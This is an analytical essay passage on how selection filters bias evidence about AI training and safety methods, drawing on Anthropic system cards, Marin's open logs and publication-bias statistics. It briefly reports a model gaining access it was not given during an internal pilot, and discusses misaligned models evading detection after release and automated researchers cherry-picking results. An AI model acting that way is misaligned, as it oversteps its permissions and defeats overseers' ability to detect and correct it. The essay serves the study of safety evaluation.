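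A released model must have passed the test that selected it, but it could still fail a fresh one. If the fresh test also catches 90 per cent of unsound models and errs independently of the first, a pass lowers the chance that the model is unsound from 9 to 1 per cent when p is 0.5, and from 1.1 to 0.1 per cent when p is 0.9.

A fresh test of a released model shows much less about the method, because the first test has already removed most of the failures. About 8 per cent of released models would fail the fresh test if p is 0.5, and about 1 per cent if p is 0.9. Twenty passes in a row by released models would therefore favour p = 0.9 over p = 0.5 by only about 4.5 to 1, compared with more than 20,000 to 1 for twenty passes in a row by candidates not yet selected.

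Anthropic tries to keep some of its safety checks independent of training. For Mythos Preview, it did not train directly against its audits or its monitoring of training and deployment. When those checks reveal a problem, its staff build a separate test that reproduces it and use that test to develop a fix. The training data for the fix come from a third source. Anthropic acknowledges that the checks still influence training indirectly, because it acts on what they find.

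Trial use within Anthropic was an important fresh test. The most concerning behaviour in the early pilot appeared during complex internal work, not in the company's evaluations, and the company wrote that it had not known how risky the model was when it first deployed it internally. Anthropic then added training tasks that penalised behaviour such as gaining access the model hadn't been given. These tasks did not copy the settings where the problems had appeared, so if later versions behave better in those settings, they have at least learned something more general than how to pass a particular exercise. But because the pilot had influenced the model's training, a clean second pilot would be weaker evidence than a clean first one would have been.

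### What outsiders and developers can see

It is hard to count candidates from the newer documents. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions testing different snapshots and states that results come from the final ones unless otherwise specified, but that passage doesn't give the number of candidates Anthropic trained or rejected. The equivalent passage for Claude Opus 4 refers to "multiple" snapshots without a total. Even a total might overstate the number of separate attempts, because several snapshots can come from one run.

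When Anthropic assessed whether Claude Opus 4 had dangerous abilities, however, it gave its decision-makers every snapshot's scores, because different snapshots were strongest in different areas. Taking the highest score in each area would tend to exaggerate what the final model can do, but it is safer to overestimate danger than to underestimate it.

Outside evaluators often test a different version of a model from the one the public gets. METR (2026) tested an early snapshot of Claude Mythos 5.2 and dates its observations to 23 September, almost seven weeks before Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the release. METR was studying the model's ability to do AI research, but the same delay in a safety test would leave readers unsure whether the developer had since removed a flaw or introduced one.

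Developers are in a much better position to judge their safety training, because they know how many candidates they rejected and why. They can also study the training method without relying on the models they release. Anthropic, for example, has deliberately tried to train misaligned models, and found that small changes to its normal training did not readily produce coherent or subtle misalignment. It cautions that those experiments used much less capable models than Mythos Preview.

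Anthropic also argues from its past releases, none of which has shown signs of dangerous, coherent goals of its own after deployment. All of those models had passed its tests, but passing did not guarantee that they would behave well in use, so their behaviour since release is further evidence. The company gives this argument less weight for Mythos Preview than it did for earlier models, because the jump in ability was larger. It accepts that a misaligned model could in principle avoid detection for many months after release, though it considers this very unlikely for models no more capable than Claude Opus 4.6.

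## Ways to repair an inference from a filtered case

An outsider who doesn't know how many attempts a developer made can try to find out, model how the filter works, calculate the most it could be hiding, or look for evidence that never passed through it.

### Counting the attempts

A drug company can run ten trials of a drug and publish only the two that went well. Since 2005, leading medical journals have generally refused to publish a trial unless the researchers entered it in a public registry, such as ClinicalTrials.gov, before enrolling the first patient. The entry states which outcome they will measure, so anyone can check whether they later reported a different one. Researchers can still leave a bad result unpublished, but readers can see that the trial was planned.

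In *Identification of and correction for publication bias*, Andrews and Kasy (2017) call a sample truncated if readers see only the published studies, and censored if they also know how many studies went unpublished. Registration turns a truncated sample into a censored one. Suppose the laboratory in the nine-to-one example registered three runs, finished all three, and announced one success. The other two must have failed, so the evidence favours the unreliable method by 9 to 1.

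The closest equivalent in AI is Marin, an open laboratory that publishes its code, data, experiments and mistakes as it goes. Marin's retrospective on a 32-billion-parameter model covers six stages of training, three of which contributed nothing to the finished model.

| Stage | Training text, in trillions of tokens | In the final model? |
|---|---|---|
| Original design, to step 80,000 | 2.679 | Yes |
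| Restart with a rebuilt optimiser state | about 0.02, with the next row | No |
| Restart with a different optimiser | | No |
| Changed design, to step 160,000 | 2.684 | Yes |
| First attempt at the closing stage | 1.074 | No |
| Second attempt at the closing stage | 1.074 | Yes |

The official total of 6.4 trillion tokens leaves out the 1.1 trillion used in the discarded stages, about one in seven of all tokens processed. A reader could also count this as one success in one attempt or three in six, depending on how they define an attempt.

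Even when every failure has been counted, we need to know what caused each one. The Marin team abandoned the first closing stage partly because the model scored about 22 points below the weakest comparison model on a test of school mathematics. The team traced the low score to test questions that had accidentally got into the training data in a different format from the standard test. Training on them seems to have made the model worse at the standard version. That failure is evidence about Marin's data handling, but not about whether the design works.

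*Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining* (Held, 2026) reports that the team ran just over 1,000 small experiments to choose the mixture of training text for a later model, and Marin has published the data from them. The team fitted a regression to the results and used it to choose the mixture, which relies less on any single lucky run than picking the mixture with the best score. If 1,000 mixtures had been equally good, the best score would have been about 3.2 standard deviations too high on average.

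Registration works in medicine because researchers need the journals, but an AI company can release a model without a journal's approval. The developers who keep open records may also differ from the ones readers most want to know about. For example, Feuer (2026), in *Post-Training in the Open*, puts one of Marin's recent models nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size.

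### Publishing negative results

Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, want machine learning researchers to publish more methods that failed to beat existing ones. They note that registering studies in advance has not caught on in the field, partly, they think, because research moves fast and plans have to change. They answer four objections to publishing failures:

- Negative results would lower the quality of published research. They accept that a paper with an improvement probably has more impact on average, and want negative results to remain a minority.
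- A failure may only reflect badly chosen settings or faulty code. They reply that a success may equally reflect lucky settings or hand-picked data.
- Researchers would start chasing some other sign of merit, such as a fashionable topic. They reply that this already happens.
- Some kinds of negative result would be easier to publish than others. They reply that the same is true of positive results.

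The second reply is weaker than it looks, because unreliable successes don't make a failure any more informative, as Marin's mathematics score shows. The fourth objection matters most to anyone estimating a success rate, because a selection of failures has also been filtered. Ten interesting failures in a journal could have come from twelve attempts or from a thousand.

They also propose changing the filter itself by having reviewers first judge a version of the paper without its results. In that round, s(x) would be the same for every x. They also suggest that winners of machine learning contests describe their earlier attempts, since winners are sure of publication and have little reason to hide their failures.

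### Automated researchers and a filtered literature

Unpublished failures may matter more as AI systems take over parts of research, because these systems learn from published work. *Dead Science Walking* (Chauhan, 2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, defines the "null result gap" as the share of published hypotheses presented as successful minus the share that are true or replicate. If psychology papers present 92 per cent of their hypotheses as successful and 36 per cent replicate, the gap is 56 percentage points.

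Chauhan argues that an automated researcher adds to this bias in three stages. It retrieves papers that resemble its hypothesis, which tend to be the supportive ones. It then writes a summary that leaves out caveats, and an automated reviewer rewards confident claims. Chauhan assigns these stages multipliers of 1.4, 1.3 and 1.2, for a combined amplification of 2.18. The multipliers are round numbers based loosely on separate studies of each stage, so the total is a first-order estimate, not a measurement of any working system.

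Lower multipliers give a product of 1.52 or 1.33, which Chauhan takes as a sign that the conclusion is robust. But any three numbers above 1 have a product above 1, so this doesn't test whether the stages add bias. And 2.18 can't be the factor by which the gap grows, since 0.56 × 2.18 is 1.22 and a gap can't exceed 1. The argument for the direction of the effect is more convincing than the number.

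Chauhan's example is ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it. Many early experiments supported it, but a large preregistered replication found little effect. An automated researcher that retrieved only the early papers could propose treatments based on the theory and support them with real citations. Chauhan recommends machine-readable databases of null results, and that each AI-assisted paper include a card showing how much of the system's source material consists of failures.

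Automated researchers can also filter their own results. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, tested such systems for four faults, including selecting results after the fact. Paper acceptances need the same care. A workshop accepted one of three papers submitted from a system called AI Scientist-v2, but people had selected the three, so *XScientist* (2026) labels the result "Not an unbiased 1/3 success rate".

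Software can log every trial with almost no effort. *Evaluating Governed LLM-Driven ML Experimentation* (2026) comes with 60 main ledgers of automated experiments, which mark each trial as kept, discarded or failed. An index lists each ledger's trial count and a digital fingerprint that would reveal later changes. One arm of the study produced no valid trials, so it has no ledger. The paper discloses this, but someone who only counted the ledgers would miss the worst result.

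### Modelling the filter

If nobody can count the hidden cases, it may still be possible to estimate how the filter works and correct for it. The economist James Heckman developed a well-known method in the 1970s for problems such as estimating what determines women's wages when researchers can observe wages only for women with jobs. It uses two equations. Applied to training runs, the first describes the score y, which depends on something known about every run, such as its computing power x. The second describes whether the developer publishes the score:

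y = βx + u

published if γz + v > 0

z stands for whatever affects publication, and u and v are everything the equations leave out. If the same hidden qualities raise both the score and the chance of publication, the correlation between u and v, ρ, is positive. Published runs then score too high for their computing power, by ρσλ on average. σ is the standard deviation of u, and λ is the height of the standard normal curve at γz divided by the area under the curve to the left of γz. That area is the chance of publication.

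The correction has three steps:

1. Use all the runs, published or not, to estimate how z affects the chance of publication.
2. Calculate λ for each published run.
3. Fit the published scores to x and λ together, so that λ absorbs the effect of the filter and no longer distorts β.

Suppose σ is 10 points and ρ is 0.5. Published scores are then about 1 point too high if developers publish 90 per cent of such runs, 4 points if they publish half, and 9 points if they publish 10 per cent.

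Heckman's method requires x and z for the hidden runs, but not their scores. It also works much better if z includes something that affects publication without affecting the score. A stock market listing that obliges a company to disclose its runs might work, although listed companies may also train better models. The method assumes that u and v follow a joint normal distribution, which nobody can fully check when half of the scores are missing.

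A single published run is not enough to estimate ρ. Even if the chance of publication is known to be 10 per cent, the correction could be anything from 0 to about 18 points as ρ goes from 0 to 1.

Andrews and Kasy's method, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2019, needs no information about the unpublished studies. It starts from Rao's weighted distribution and estimates s from a pattern that the filter leaves in the published results.

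One method uses replications to measure the filter. Suppose researchers repeat many published experiments exactly and report every repeat. Without a filter, the original and the repeat would be interchangeable, so a statistically significant original with an insignificant repeat would be as common as the reverse. If the filter acted only on the originals, any imbalance must come from it. If 60 pairs have a significant original and an insignificant repeat, and 2 have the reverse, significant results are 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones.

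The other version compares small studies with large ones. If the true effects don't depend on the size of the study, estimates from small studies should have the same average as those from large studies but vary more. If results near zero are missing from the small studies, the filter probably removed them.

Once s is known, the correction works even for one study. The corrected estimate is the true effect at which half of all published results would be lower than the one observed. Suppose a journal publishes every significant result and a tenth of the others, and a study reports an effect 2.2 standard errors above zero. The corrected estimate is about 1.1 standard errors, and the corrected 95 per cent confidence interval includes zero. The correction would hardly change a result of 5 standard errors.

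Andrews and Kasy used 18 laboratory experiments in economics to estimate that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones. The sample is small, so the true ratio could be as low as about 12. The people who repeated the experiments had also picked the most important significant finding in each paper, so the estimate reflects their choices as well as the journals'. After Andrews and Kasy corrected for this selection, 12 of the 18 confidence intervals included zero, compared with 2 before.

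This method is of limited use for a single AI training run because estimating s takes many published cases, and even then the method gives only ratios of publication rates. A laboratory that publishes all of its successes and a tenth of its failures leaves the same pattern as one that publishes half of its successes and a twentieth of its failures. A reader with one case has to get s from another source, such as other laboratories or a former employee.

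The second limitation is that a correction can't recover evidence that the filter destroyed, even if the reader knows the filter perfectly. If a laboratory never publishes failures, the correction removes the false impression that a published success gives, but the success then favours no value of θ over any other.

### Bounding the answer

A reader who doesn't trust any model of the filter can still bound the success rate by assuming the worst and the best about the hidden cases. Suppose a laboratory has announced 8 successful runs and may have hidden up to 12 other runs. If it hid 12 and all of them failed, 8 of 20 runs succeeded, or 40 per cent. If it hid none, or if all the hidden runs succeeded, the rate is 100 per cent. The true success rate therefore lies between 40 and 100 per cent, whatever the laboratory's reasons for hiding runs.

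In general, with k known successes, f known failures and at most H hidden runs, the success rate lies between

k / (k + f + H) and (k + H) / (k + f + H)

| What the laboratory discloses, besides 8 successes | Lowest success rate | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | just above 0% | 100% |
| It made at most 20 attempts | 40% | 100% |
| It made at most 12 attempts | 67% | 100% |
| It made at most 10 attempts | 80% | 100% |
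| It made at most 20 attempts, and at least 5 failed | 40% | 75% |
| It made 20 attempts, and 12 failed | 40% | 40% |

Disclosing a cap on the number of attempts raises the lower limit, but only disclosing failures reduces the upper limit. A laboratory can disclose both fairly easily, since neither requires it to explain its methods.

These limits apply to the runs that took place. The chance that the next run will succeed is less certain. Even with 8 successes in 20 known attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true rate is 19 to 64 per cent. With up to 12 hidden runs, the range widens to about 19 to 100 per cent. If the laboratory made at most 10 attempts, the lower end rises to about 44 per cent.

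When a laboratory discloses no upper limit on how many training runs it started, its budget may provide one. If every failed run used its full budget, OpenAI's other spending on computing in 2024 would have paid for at most eleven more runs the size of GPT-4.5, which implies that at least one such run in twelve succeeded, or 8 per cent. If failed runs stopped after using 30 per cent of their budgets, the same money would have paid for 38 of them, and the minimum success rate would fall below 3 per cent. A useful upper limit therefore has to include runs that were stopped early.

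### Evidence that the filter doesn't touch

A second, independent origin of life on Mars would be evidence of this kind. The date when Earth formed, which Tegmark and Bostrom used, is partly evidence of this kind too. But scientists looking for a second origin would have to report the places where they found nothing. Otherwise the evidence would be filtered by what gets reported instead of by the need for observers to exist.

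For a training run, the equivalent is a measurement that the developers commit to before they know the result. Marin's *About Delphi* describes a forecast registered in advance for a 25-billion-parameter model. The team predicted the model's final loss to within 0.2 per cent, using 1/300 of the computing that the run itself needed. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, reports that a later 129-billion-parameter model came within 1 per cent of its registered forecast. The team had made the forecasts public, so it could not quietly drop one that missed. Readers would still need to know how many forecasts there were.

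Announcing a run early also removes part of the filter. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) appeared in early September, about two weeks into the run, and linked to a public forecast of the model's score on a standard test. Dial (2026), in *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B*, reports that pretraining finished on 5 November. Readers of the announcement could count this as a success in a run picked in advance, except that the run had already got through its first two weeks. The score is a fair test of the forecasting method only if the forecast allowed for the changes the team made during the run, including two changes to the mix of training text.

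Developers can also repeat small training runs and publish every result, as van der Wal and colleagues did with different seeds. To apply the findings to a large model, they have to assume that the quantity they measured changes regularly with model size. This assumption seems to hold best for loss. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, note that loss can follow a smooth curve while performance on individual tasks improves, levels off or gets worse. However, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, find that a simple formula predicts accuracy on several popular tests directly from the training budget, as long as the ratio of training text to parameters stays fixed.

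Small models are least useful for forecasting abilities they don't have yet. In Marin's Delphi models, accuracy on the tests stays close to chance below about 10²¹ training operations. The probabilities the models assign to correct answers improve smoothly even below that level, so the team forecasts these probabilities first, then converts them into accuracy using a curve fitted to other models.

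Stability may be even harder to predict. Marin had trained an 8-billion-parameter model without trouble, and according to its log, trial runs at 22 and 70 billion parameters had also been smooth. So the team trained its 32-billion-parameter model without a technique known to prevent spikes in the loss. After about 70,000 steps, the spikes became so bad that the team had to add the technique, after which the spikes disappeared.

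A larger and a smaller model had both been stable, so size alone doesn't explain the failure. The trials may have been too short, or the settings may have suited the other models better. Three smooth runs were also weak evidence because, even if size made no difference, they would rule out only failure rates above 63 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence.

### What a training report should disclose

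A training report could make most of these repairs possible without revealing the recipe. It should include:

- the number of full-scale runs started, with a definition of what counts as a run, so that readers can calculate a success rate or at least a lower limit;
- how far each abandoned run got and why it stopped, so that they can separate faults in the method from broken hardware and estimate what the failures cost;
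- the number of rollbacks and the amount of training on discarded branches, so that they can judge how stable the training was;
- the total computing used for the project, including small experiments, so that they can estimate the cost of development and check the number of runs;
- the number of versions compared on each published test, so that they can correct the best score for luck;
- the number of candidates that failed each safety test, and whether the developers used that test to guide training, so that they can judge the safety method as well as the released model;
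- every forecast made before the run, with its date and result, so that they can tell how well the developers predict what their larger models will do;
- the results of all repeated small runs, including the bad ones, so that they can see how much varies by chance.
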